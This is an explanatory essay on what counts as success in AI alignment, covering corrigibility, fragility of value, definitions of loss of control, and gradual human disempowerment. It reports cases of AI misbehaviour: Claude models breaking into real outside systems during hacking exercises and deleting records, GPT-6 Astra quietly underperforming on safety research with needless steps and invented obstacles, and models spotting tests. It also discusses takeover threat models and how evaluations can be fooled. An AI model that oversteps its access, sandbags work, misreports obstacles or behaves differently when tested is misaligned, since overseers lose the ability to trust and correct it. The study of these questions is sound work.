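### Ruling with exactly the right values

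The best-known form of complete alignment is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Nobody can write down everything that people value, and people's present wishes rest partly on ignorance. Under CEV, the AI would therefore work out, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would then act on the wishes that agree with one another.

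In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts two approaches to alignment, building a *sovereign* and building a *corrigible* AI. A sovereign wants exactly what people would want after such extrapolation, so people could safely let it shape all the galaxies even though it would not let them stop it. A corrigible AI does not want exactly what people want, yet somehow does not kill them or take over. (More narrowly, "corrigible" describes an AI that does not resist correction, retraining or shutdown.) He thinks blurring the two approaches can confuse people about how hard alignment is, because each fails for a different reason.

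In MIRI's essay, Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both. He thinks human values are too complicated to teach to a sovereign on the first try. He finds a corrigible AI less hopeless, but almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, so corrigibility conflicts with the reasoning that makes the AI capable. He compares making an AI corrigible to getting a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but he expects it to break on new ones. He reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to get itself shut down.

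Carlsmith is not sure that alignment efforts should end with a sovereign AI, even a perfect one. An AI with perfect long-term values would have much the same reasons to seize power as any other AI, because flawed and quarrelling humans, left in charge, would probably not bring about the best outcome. If it seized power, people would lose control, but the future would still be good. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, he also rejects the idea that AIs must be fit to become dictators of the universe.

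In his 2024 notes, Carlsmith also questions whether "values on reflection" are well defined, since different ways of reflecting may lead a person to different conclusions. He suggests that an AI that answered questions honestly could give people most of what they want from the idea. They could ask it whether they would regret a decision if they understood it better, or what ten copies of themselves would conclude after a long debate. They would still have to choose which of these imagined selves to listen to.

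### Why slightly wrong values might be disastrous

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), sets out the argument for demanding exactly the right values:

1. AIs that developers make with anything like current techniques will have motivations that are not exactly right.
2. What such AIs want most is a world that is almost worthless by human standards.
3. Superintelligent AIs of this kind will be able to get what they want most, by taking over the world and pursuing their goals as hard as they can.
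4. So if developers build such superintelligences, the AIs will take over and make the world almost worthless.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their version of the first premise is stronger, because they expect AIs to end up with a complicated mix of alien drives that happened to earn high scores in training.

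Soares illustrated this on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A liking for sweet and fatty food led early humans to eat healthily, but with better technology, it led people to invent Oreos and Doritos. Similarly, an AI that is helpful today could pursue something very different when it has more options. Carlsmith objects that evolution could not have aimed human motives directly at reproductive success, because early humans had no such concept. AIs, however, learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human writing early in training, so developers at least have concepts to aim at. He grants that AIs may still not care about honesty or helpfulness, and finds it plausible that their motives will be somewhat alien.

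Yudkowsky calls the idea behind the second premise the *fragility of value*. Two measures of how good things are may match for ordinary options but diverge for extreme ones. Suppose people value five things, and an AI that cares about only four of them gives each of those four 25 of its 100 units of resources and the fifth none. If the value of the result is the product of the five amounts, it is zero. If the value is the sum of their square roots, it is 20, only 11% less than the roughly 22.4 from an even split among all five. How much value a small error destroys therefore depends on whether more of one good thing can make up for the lack of another.

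Yudkowsky no longer relies much on near misses like this one. According to a remark Carlsmith quotes, he thinks current technology is too crude to produce an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music and freedom. He expects goals that look roughly right in training but would be best satisfied by a world far from what anyone intended, and an AI with such goals might care about none of the five things.

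In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope that an AI with partly good values would give people a partly good future. An AI that gave exactly the right values a small weight might leave people something once it had satisfied its other wants. But an AI with a distorted version of those values might prefer something else to flourishing people and leave them nothing. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives reasons why humans might still survive. The AIs might care about them slightly, or someone else with power, perhaps aliens, might reward the AIs for keeping them alive. Even if humans survived, the future might have little value. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is less concerned with human death than with the likelihood that such AIs would create nothing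 of much value in humanity's place.

Carlsmith thinks nobody has worked out the case for fragility rigorously. The usual arguments also imply that small differences between two people, or within one person over time, would lead to disaster if either set of values guided the whole future. AIs probably differ from humans far more than humans differ from one another, but he thinks anyone who accepts these arguments should worry about humans too. The arguments are also weaker for an AI that mainly wants to prevent suffering, or one that cares how things go by other people's standards.

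### Whether safe motives can be imperfect

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the limit would ruin the future. He concludes that nobody should use current techniques to build a sovereign, which he did not want to do anyway. He wants AIs that follow instructions and reject any chance to go rogue, whether or not the future they most prefer would be good for humans.

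Carlsmith explains the difference with a rule against lying. Someone who follows it refuses to lie now, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later, because they are not trying to minimise lying. An obedient AI would likewise accept an instruction to shut down now, although it could not obey anyone afterwards.

Carlsmith thinks such motives can tolerate errors. Suppose an AI cares not about honesty but about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. The AI can still be safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Similarly, a slightly wrong concept of a cat is often good enough for recognising cats in new photographs, though it might fail badly at producing the most cat-like image possible. Even if the AI did look for the most "schmonest" action, the result might be odd but need not be a bid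 for power, because power helps with almost any long-term goal but doesn't help in the same way with making a present action honest. Carlsmith has not seen an argument that *corrigibility* is fragile comparable to the argument that value is fragile.

But people also want AIs to achieve things over long periods. If someone tells an AI to make as much money as it can in ten years without breaking the law, the goal conflicts with the restriction. An AI that will not lie may find a way to take power without lying, a problem that researchers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour*. The restriction must also have the right weight. If it has too little, the AI will break it when the stakes are high, and if it has too much, the AI may be too cautious to be useful. This is another reason Carlsmith also wants to limit the AI's options.

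One reader replied that ordinary training will teach an AI above all to complete tasks, so it will treat an order to stop as an obstacle. The reader thought rules against disobedience would constrain that aim without changing it. The reader would rather make empowering the person it works for the AI's main goal, so that its planning favours keeping that person in control. That would remove much of the conflict, but developers would still have to instil the goal reliably.

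Carlsmith's optimism depends largely on how different the dangerous situations are from those in training. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike those in its training, because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to raise an AI's abilities only while it has no chance to go rogue, then test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. They might also keep training it on its real work.

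In November 2025 Carlsmith guessed that future AIs could do a lot of useful safety research if they followed instructions about as reliably as chatbots did then. He noted that AIs had so far misbehaved mostly for recognisable reasons, such as to finish a task, and not for strange long-term goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fit this pattern, but they also disregarded instructions, which counts against relying on obedience. Carlsmith still finds it extremely frightening to rely on alien minds to reject power, and hopes that early AIs will help people find another way to build superintelligence.

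### What easier technical goals ask of people

In 2019, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, compared five "success stories", each describing how safety research might help bring about a good future. In a *Sovereign Singleton*, an AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values. A *Pivotal Tool* performs a limited pivotal act and then waits for instructions. A *Corrigible Contender* acts on its users' short-term preferences and competes with other AIs for resources and influence. An *Interim Quality-of-Life Improver* is a safer system that people use to cure diseases and solve other problems while world powers limit AI by agreement and researchers work on safety. A *Research Assistant* helps a leading project extend its lead so that it can pursue one of the other stories.

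| Success story | Autonomy of the AI | Difficulty of the safety work | Reliance on "human safety" | Lead needed over rival AIs | Can give up performance for safety | Needs close cooperation between world powers | Limits on who can use the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sovereign Singleton | High | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pivotal Tool | Low | Medium | High | High | Yes | No | Yes |
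| Corrigible Contender | Medium | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Interim Quality-of-Life Improver | Low | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research Assistant | Low | Low | Medium | Low | To some extent | No | Yes |

"Human safety" here is roughly people's ability to use such power wisely. The Sovereign Singleton relies on it least but needs the hardest technical work, since the AI must have the right values from the start. The Pivotal Tool is technically easier, but its users must choose the right act and then resist misusing what they have built. The safety work for an Interim Quality-of-Life Improver is easier still, but only because governments hold back the dangerous systems. The trade-off is not exact, since a Corrigible Contender is both technically difficult and heavily reliant on people, because it has to stay competitive and anyone can use one.

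The AI researcher David Krueger disputed the column on human safety, which he found confusing in general, and thought the Pivotal Tool should score low. He imagined competent, careful people telling the AI to give them a way to shut down unsafe AI projects as they intended, with as little disruption as possible. Another participant replied that the plan still relies on those people, and that Krueger was judging how likely they were to fail. The users of such a tool face temptation for as long as they have it. Dai had warned elsewhere that AIs might give people power faster than their moral judgement could develop, or persuade them with false moral arguments while sincerely trying to help.

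Krueger and his critic were partly answering different questions. A plan that rests on ten unusually careful people relies on them heavily, even if they are unlikely to fail. A comment on the table also suggested lowering the Corrigible Contender's score to medium, assuming the AI would follow what its users would prefer after reflection, not just what they say they want now.

### Where the bars disagree

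Future 2, in which rogue AIs rule and humans live in comfort, passes Yudkowsky's "any survivors" test. It fails near-term and permanent safety because humans have lost control, and the rulers are not intent-aligned. But if the AIs' values happen to exactly match those people would endorse after reflection, the AIs are completely aligned, and the future might be superb. Future 1, in which billions die but a few people survive, also passes the "any survivors" test but appears to fail Yudkowsky's billion-death bar. Strictly speaking, that bar concerns the odds beforehand, so no single outcome can show whether a project met it.

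Future 4, a permanent ban on superintelligence, achieves permanent safety without anyone aligning anything. It would also serve the purpose of a pivotal act, although *AGI Ruin* dismisses the idea that people can simply decide not to build AGI. Future 5, with a superintelligence that is safe only for mathematics, looks much worse by Yudkowsky's standard. Like the sponge, it doesn't stop other developers from building a dangerous superintelligence, unless its mathematics somehow provides a way to do so.

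The AIs in futures 3 and 6 could be perfectly intent-aligned. This may not be enough in future 3, where people can no longer take power back from obedient AIs. The case for complete alignment becomes much stronger if nobody can correct the AIs' instructions. In future 6, whether the AIs are completely aligned depends on whose reflection counts. An AI could share exactly the values its selfish ruler would endorse after reflection and still be badly misaligned with everyone else.

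In Future 7, AI provides safe and widely shared help but achieves little of what was possible. This future can meet every standard except perhaps complete alignment. An AI with exactly the right values might achieve far more if people let it act freely, but they would have to give up the power to correct it before they could be sure its values were right.

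## Failure as a matter of degree, and how it is judged today

Loss of control, as Carlsmith defines it, is an end state for the whole planet, and people could confirm it only once it was too late to do much about it. An official deciding this year whether a company must report an incident needs a standard for smaller events. Lawmakers have begun to write such standards, but the thresholds vary widely. The code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers an AI that cheats on a test. A January 2025 safety report by an international panel of experts counted an event as loss of control only if there was "no clear path to regaining control", a standard that no AI on the market came close to meeting.

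### Severity and persistence

Definitions like these cover different parts of one spectrum, according to *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025). The paper, from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes events by their severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, both by stopping the AI from doing more and by halting whatever it has already set in motion. Interrupting the harm does not require undoing the damage already done.

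To find out what writers on the subject have in mind, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to put a price on. The group then used the estimated economic loss as a stand-in for both measures, on a logarithmic scale:

score = 100 × log(loss in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)

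A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, roughly the dollar figure the group puts on human extinction, scores 100. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds a little under 7 points.

Two thresholds divide the scale into three classes. The lower one is $1.4 billion, or 62 points. In 2011 the US government treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Anything smaller is a *Deviation*. In one real case, an AI coding tool deleted a company's entire database although people had told it not to change anything. The upper threshold is existential catastrophe. *Strict* loss of control is beyond this threshold. It is permanent and affects everyone, and the clearest case is human extinction. Everything between the two thresholds is *Bounded*. In one such scenario, taken from other researchers,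 an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation. The least expensive cost about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues infer that a Deviation is not really a loss of control, and they worry that using the term for deleted databases would raise false alarms. That worry is reasonable, but the inference is weak because they drew their scenarios from writing about the dangers of future AI, where few people would bother to work out the cost of a deleted database. They also acknowledge that some Deviations may be early warnings of something larger, and that it may be hard to say when people lost control.

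A more serious weakness is that the group could not estimate persistence separately, so it gave each scenario the same score on both measures. All 12 lie on a diagonal line, and the chart cannot show what happens when severity and persistence differ. They might differ greatly in future 2, where rogue AIs rule but humans live in comfort. Humans would lose power permanently, perhaps with no economic damage. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because its effects are so uncertain.

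Stix and colleagues' classes also ignore motives. An AI that starts a war through a malfunction can cause a Bounded or even a Strict loss of control, whereas Carlsmith would ask whether rogue AIs had ended up in charge. Stix and colleagues expect societies to give AIs so much access to important systems that a single trigger would be enough to cause disaster. Solving alignment would remove one kind of trigger, but they doubt that anyone can rule out malfunctions in advance. For them, being prepared means keeping triggers from causing disaster for as long as AIs have that access, so success would be an ongoing task.

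### Control as getting what one sets out to get

The discussion so far takes the meaning of control for granted. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize most writing on the subject for doing the same. They define being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be attainable, but not certain to happen anyway. For example, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, and a lottery player who doesn't cheat has no control over whether they win.

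The definition concerns what people can get done, which may or may not involve making an AI do anything. A farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Chin and colleagues think control has four requirements, and that AI systems already in use can damage each of them:

- People must be able to set goals and change them later. Recommendation algorithms that draw users into extremism can replace a productive goal with a much worse one.
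- They need a working control loop, which means noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on it, over and over until they reach the goal. People who let an AI make their decisions for long enough may get worse at deciding.
- They need *requisite variety*, a term from cybernetics for having enough strength, speed and range of response to deal with whatever gets in the way. AI-generated fake evidence can swamp a court.
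- The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Air Canada's chatbot gave customers discounts that went against company policy.

None of these cases requires superintelligence. In the court example, judges can lose control of their caseload because there is too much forged material to check, even though no person or AI gains the control they lost. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control to AI far below the level of superintelligence, and that this has long been possible.

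Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to somebody and to some level. A court can lose control of its schedule while the justice system still works, and one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. Future 6, in which one selfish ruler commands obedient superintelligence, is a victory under Carlsmith's rules. On Chin and colleagues' account, the ruler is in control, but nearly everyone else may have lost it. In future 2, individuals may still be able to set and reach many goals, but humanity can no longer decide how the world runs.

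This definition is so broad that it does not distinguish alignment failures from other problems. Perfectly obedient AIs could write all that forged evidence, and a plague or a bad government can also stop people from reaching their goals. The definition is better suited to describing what people have lost than to judging whether an AI system behaved as it should.

### When getting control back is costly or impossible

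February's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the newest expert review, defines loss of control much more narrowly. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The later *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* keeps the older wording about having no clear path to regaining control. If the only way to stop a runaway AI were to switch off every large data centre in the world, for example, people would have a clear but ruinous path. That would be a loss of control under the newer wording, but arguably not under the older one.

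*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its scheme for handling emergencies on whether recovery is costly or impossible. It notes that an irreversible loss need not end in extinction, because people might live on indefinitely in a dystopia or at the margins of a world that AIs run. The scheme can therefore include future 2, which a scale of economic damage would probably miss. A *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) sets a lower bar for loss of control. It applies the term when a model strays so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or contain the undesired results. That definition could include a single company losing control of one model for an afternoon.

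The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, AI systems undermine human control, for example by disabling the tools people use to monitor them. In a passive loss, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they can no longer exercise control, though no AI has worked against them. The report's chapter on loss of control covers only active loss. The Singapore statement covers both, and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous AIs.

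There is some early evidence on the habits that could lead to passive loss. In one clinical study cited in the 2026 report, doctors became about 6% worse at finding tumours without AI after working with it for several months. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. These results concern one skill and one task, which is far from a society forgetting how to govern itself, as might have happened in future 3.

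| Case | Carlsmith | Stix and colleagues | Chin and colleagues | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI tool deletes a company's database | No loss of control | Deviation | The company loses some control over its data | No loss of control |
| An AI locks people out of critical systems, and recovery is slow | At most a loss of control over part of civilisation | Bounded | Hospitals and ports lose control | Active loss, if recovery is extremely costly |
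| Future 2: rogue AIs rule and humans live in comfort | Loss of control | Outside the study | Humanity loses control, though individuals may keep some | Active loss |
| Future 3: people hand over everything and cannot take it back | No loss of control if the AIs are obedient | Outside the study | Humanity loses control at the highest level | Passive loss |

The 2026 report names three conditions for an active loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have, or can get, the opportunity. This opportunity depends on how important the systems around the AI are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. The report judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough, partly because agents could not work on their own for long and tended to lose track of longer tasks.

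That part of the judgement was soon out of date. In January 2026, the month before the report came out, an early version of a Claude model broke into real outside systems during a test, and nobody noticed until August. The break-in happened in one of a set of runs that each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

### What companies and evaluators counted in 2026

The January break-in was one of four that Anthropic, which makes Claude, assessed in September 2026. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a real security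 company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In September it withdrew that description. There had been plenty of evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that they were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls the behaviour misaligned and identifies two faults in it: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it is willing to keep pursuing a task even when this could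 do harm.

Anthropic also reported that it had not found the models pursuing any goal beyond the exercise, coordinating with other AIs or trying to hide what they had done. Its verdict depends more on these findings than on the amount of damage. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the incidents would almost certainly be Deviations, the same level as the deleted database. Carlsmith's terms capture more of what is worrying about the incidents, because under them a model that takes access nobody meant it to have has gone rogue in a small way, even if people soon stop it.

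A model can also fall short without harming anyone outside the company. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (2026), the model was less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done, and it would continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet" the company's bar. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less prone to give up when a task got hard. OpenAI has found it difficult to make a model more persistent without also making it overstep.

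OpenAI's standard is close to Christiano's intent alignment. The test is whether the system does what its user wants, asks when it should and reports honestly, regardless of what happens afterwards. But OpenAI sets the standard itself, and outsiders know only roughly how strict it is.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, asks how likely a catastrophe is. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise that assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic also assesses itself in this way. In August, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

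METR reviewed that claim in October. It questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low, and Mowshowitz also notes both points in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). A low risk rating does not by itself mean that the models are well aligned, because they may just be too weak to cause a catastrophe. Their weakness is a good reason to think people are safe from these models now, but it gives no assurance about more capable models with the same faults.

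### A model that quietly did less

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a failure that falls well short of a loss of control as Carlsmith or the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, though the European code, read literally, would cover it. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra did oddly poor work on safety research. The model added unnecessary preliminary steps, dropped solutions that were working and reported obstacles that did not exist. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes a researcher whose project on sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

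To check this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of technically identical coding tasks. Only the names and explanatory text differed, so one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost no gap.

Astra did not openly refuse most of this work, and the gap was still 5 percentage points after OpenAI removed the refusals from the comparison. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also removed every case in which the model's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI found no sign that the model was strategically holding back safety research, though it could not rule out motives that never appeared in the written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra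 Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a simpler explanation from Marcus Williams, that the model treats such tasks as "sketchy" but avoids saying no.

In Carlsmith's terms, this is a failure of elicitation. Astra could have done better work, and the people using it could not easily tell. They still had control of it, since they could switch it off or use another model, and one of them did. An honest refusal would have been less of a problem, because a researcher who is refused can look for help elsewhere, while one who gets poor work may conclude that the idea was bad.

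The loss is modest and the model was far from superintelligent, but the case is important because of the kind of work it affected. Carlsmith's plan relies on AIs helping to make later AIs safe, and a model that silently does a third less of that work weakens the plan without anything like a revolt. Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responded that a surprise like this means developers don't know what is going on inside their models and should back off. His conclusion goes further than the finding, but OpenAI did not identify the cause. The gap had grown from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and in some tests one of the graders that give out those rewards somewhat favoured covert underperformance. The gap also disappeared when OpenAI subtracted the changes one set of training examples had made to the model.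 But OpenAI could not show that either the grader or the examples were responsible.

### Why success is hard to verify beforehand

Incidents, release tests and risk reviews all concern AIs that could not have taken over the world. The situation that matters most is one in which an AI could take over. Nobody can test this with a real opportunity, because an AI that failed the test would already have taken over. Testers can give the AI a fake opportunity to do so instead, but then the result depends on whether the AI treats it as real.

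AI models have become good at recognising when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and did so much more often than its predecessor. Apollo Research therefore concluded that its own tests of the model were of little use, according to Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent and aligned model”* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests.

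The Claude incidents show the opposite mistake, in which a model treats the real world as a test. Anthropic has since recreated the Mythos 5 episode as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The lower rate looks like progress, but the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The result doesn't show whether they would have behaved better on the real internet or persuaded themselves that it was simulated too.

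Tests of what seems to be the same trait can even give opposite results. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be true because the settings differed, but someone who had seen only one would have got the wrong impression of how the model had changed. Anthropic wrote in a November post that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", according to *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026).

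Even a perfect score supports only a limited conclusion. If an AI passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on tests of that kind is below 3/*n*. An AI that passes ten thousand tests could therefore still fail about three times in every ten thousand tries, and if thousands of companies use it, it could face ten thousand tries in a day. The calculation also assumes that real situations resemble the tests, which is in doubt when an AI becomes much more capable.

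The absence of takeover attempts outside the laboratory is similarly limited as evidence. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that today's AIs would never try to take over and that they would try as soon as they were sure to succeed. On either view, no attempt is expected while the AIs are too weak to succeed, so another year without one leaves the odds unchanged. Most people's suspicions are less extreme than the second view, and an AI with bad motives and poor judgement might well try too early and get caught. In that case, a year without an attempt is some reassurance. How much depends on how patient a hostile AI is expected to be, and how realistic about its chances.

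Recorded failures are easier to learn from than clean records. The break-ins established that certain models would attack real systems under certain conditions, and no later success changes that. Nobody knows how such tendencies change with scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found too little evidence to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a risk of losing control. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

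### The case that alignment is going better than feared

Some researchers had nevertheless become much more hopeful by the start of 2026. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), Adrià Garriga-Alonso says he left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on keeping AI under human control. He thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

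Part of the case is that developers no longer have to teach human values from nothing. In the 2010s, leading AI systems learned by trial and error in games and simulations, and it was unclear how anyone would teach them a concept such as "harmful". Today's models first learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they have the concept before developers start shaping their behaviour. But Carlsmith grants that an AI may understand what people want and still not care about it.

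Garriga-Alonso also argues that humanity can learn from its mistakes, though many people in the field used to think it had to get alignment right on the first try. He thinks it can fail many times and still be fine, because no new model will suddenly be powerful enough to overcome everyone else. New models cost enormous amounts of money and improve slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth. Researchers also deliberately create small misaligned models to practise on, and use weaker AIs that they trust to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says basic versions of such oversight have worked better than he expected.

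The events of 2026 give this argument some support. The break-ins and the covert underperformance were failures that people survived, and developers wrote new tests in response. Biased reasoning has also become less common across Anthropic's released models. But progress has been less steady than the argument suggests. The covert underperformance seen in Astra was almost absent from the previous model, and GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its limits. Learning from mistakes also requires noticing them. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behaviour as bad as Mythos 5's, and about seven months passed before anyone found the January break-in.

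Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, agrees that developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he thinks they are working "on easy mode", because the models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Greenblatt share this worry. People can check much of what today's models do, and Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once people can no longer do this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects trouble to be especially likely as AIs become more powerful than humans, because they will then have far more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing.

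Garriga-Alonso and his critics therefore agree about much of the record so far. They disagree about whether what people learn from weaker systems will still apply to systems they cannot check, and whether people could try again after a failure at that stage. If capability grows smoothly, each model will be only slightly harder to oversee than the last, and the lessons have a good chance of carrying over. The argument is much weaker if oversight can fail abruptly while capability grows smoothly, as it might if one model is just good enough to deceive every monitor that caught its predecessor.

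Not everyone who thinks alignment is achievable expects developers to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, believes safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only if governments coordinate and someone pays for much more safety work.

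## The view that giving up human control is failure, even by consent

Under most of the tests described so far, alignment fails when an AI does something its makers did not intend. By those tests, it would not be a failure if people handed everything to obedient machines and could not get it back. Some people call that a failure too, even if everyone gave up their power willingly.

Carlsmith's definition of loss of control leaves out voluntary transfers of power. Carlsmith gives law-abiding AI citizens as one example of AIs that could hold power without being either rogue or under human control. On the opposing view, any outcome in which humans don't hold power is a failure, even if they gave it up willingly. If people retired and well-behaved AIs ran the world forever, people who hold this view would say that what they most wanted to prevent had happened. Carlsmith thinks people should perhaps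 embrace something like that in the end.

One could also take a middle view, that a handover is a failure only if people did not really consent to it. How much this differs from the other two views depends on what counts as real consent.

### How people could lose power without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for the wider definition of failure. The catastrophe it describes could happen without a sudden leap in AI ability or an AI that seizes power.

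One argument for this view starts from the reasons economies and governments serve people even as well as they do. One reason is that people exert some direct control by voting and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions have always needed human labour and thought to function. Nobody designed this second safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. AI that can do people's work would remove it, and would weaken votes and purchases too.

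Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have wages to spend. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical hammer factory owner who can buy robots that make hammers far faster than the staff, along with AI agents to run the business side. An owner who refuses may lose out to a rival who accepts. Once most owners have accepted, people earn a smaller share of what the economy produces, and companies run by AIs do much of their trade with one another. Suppose people do 60% of all spending today, and the economy then grows tenfold while their own spending doubles. People are richer, but their share of spending has fallen to 12%, so a company loses little by ignoring them.

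Governments need people as well. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices and serve in the army, so a government that treats them badly enough risks strikes, revolts and soldiers who refuse to shoot. A government that taxes AI companies and uses AIs as officials and police has less to fear. States funded mainly by oil are a rough precedent, since many of them don't need much from their citizens and give them little say. Elections might continue, but the winners would depend on AIs to tell them what was happening, draft laws and carry them out.

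Culture has so far needed people to pass it on, and a way of life that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reader's notes on the paper, calls it a great point that culture has had to keep humans economically productive, and so alive, and that this constraint disappears once AI makes their labour obsolete. If AIs write most of the news and stories, choose what people see and keep them company, ideas that are bad for people could spread much further than before.

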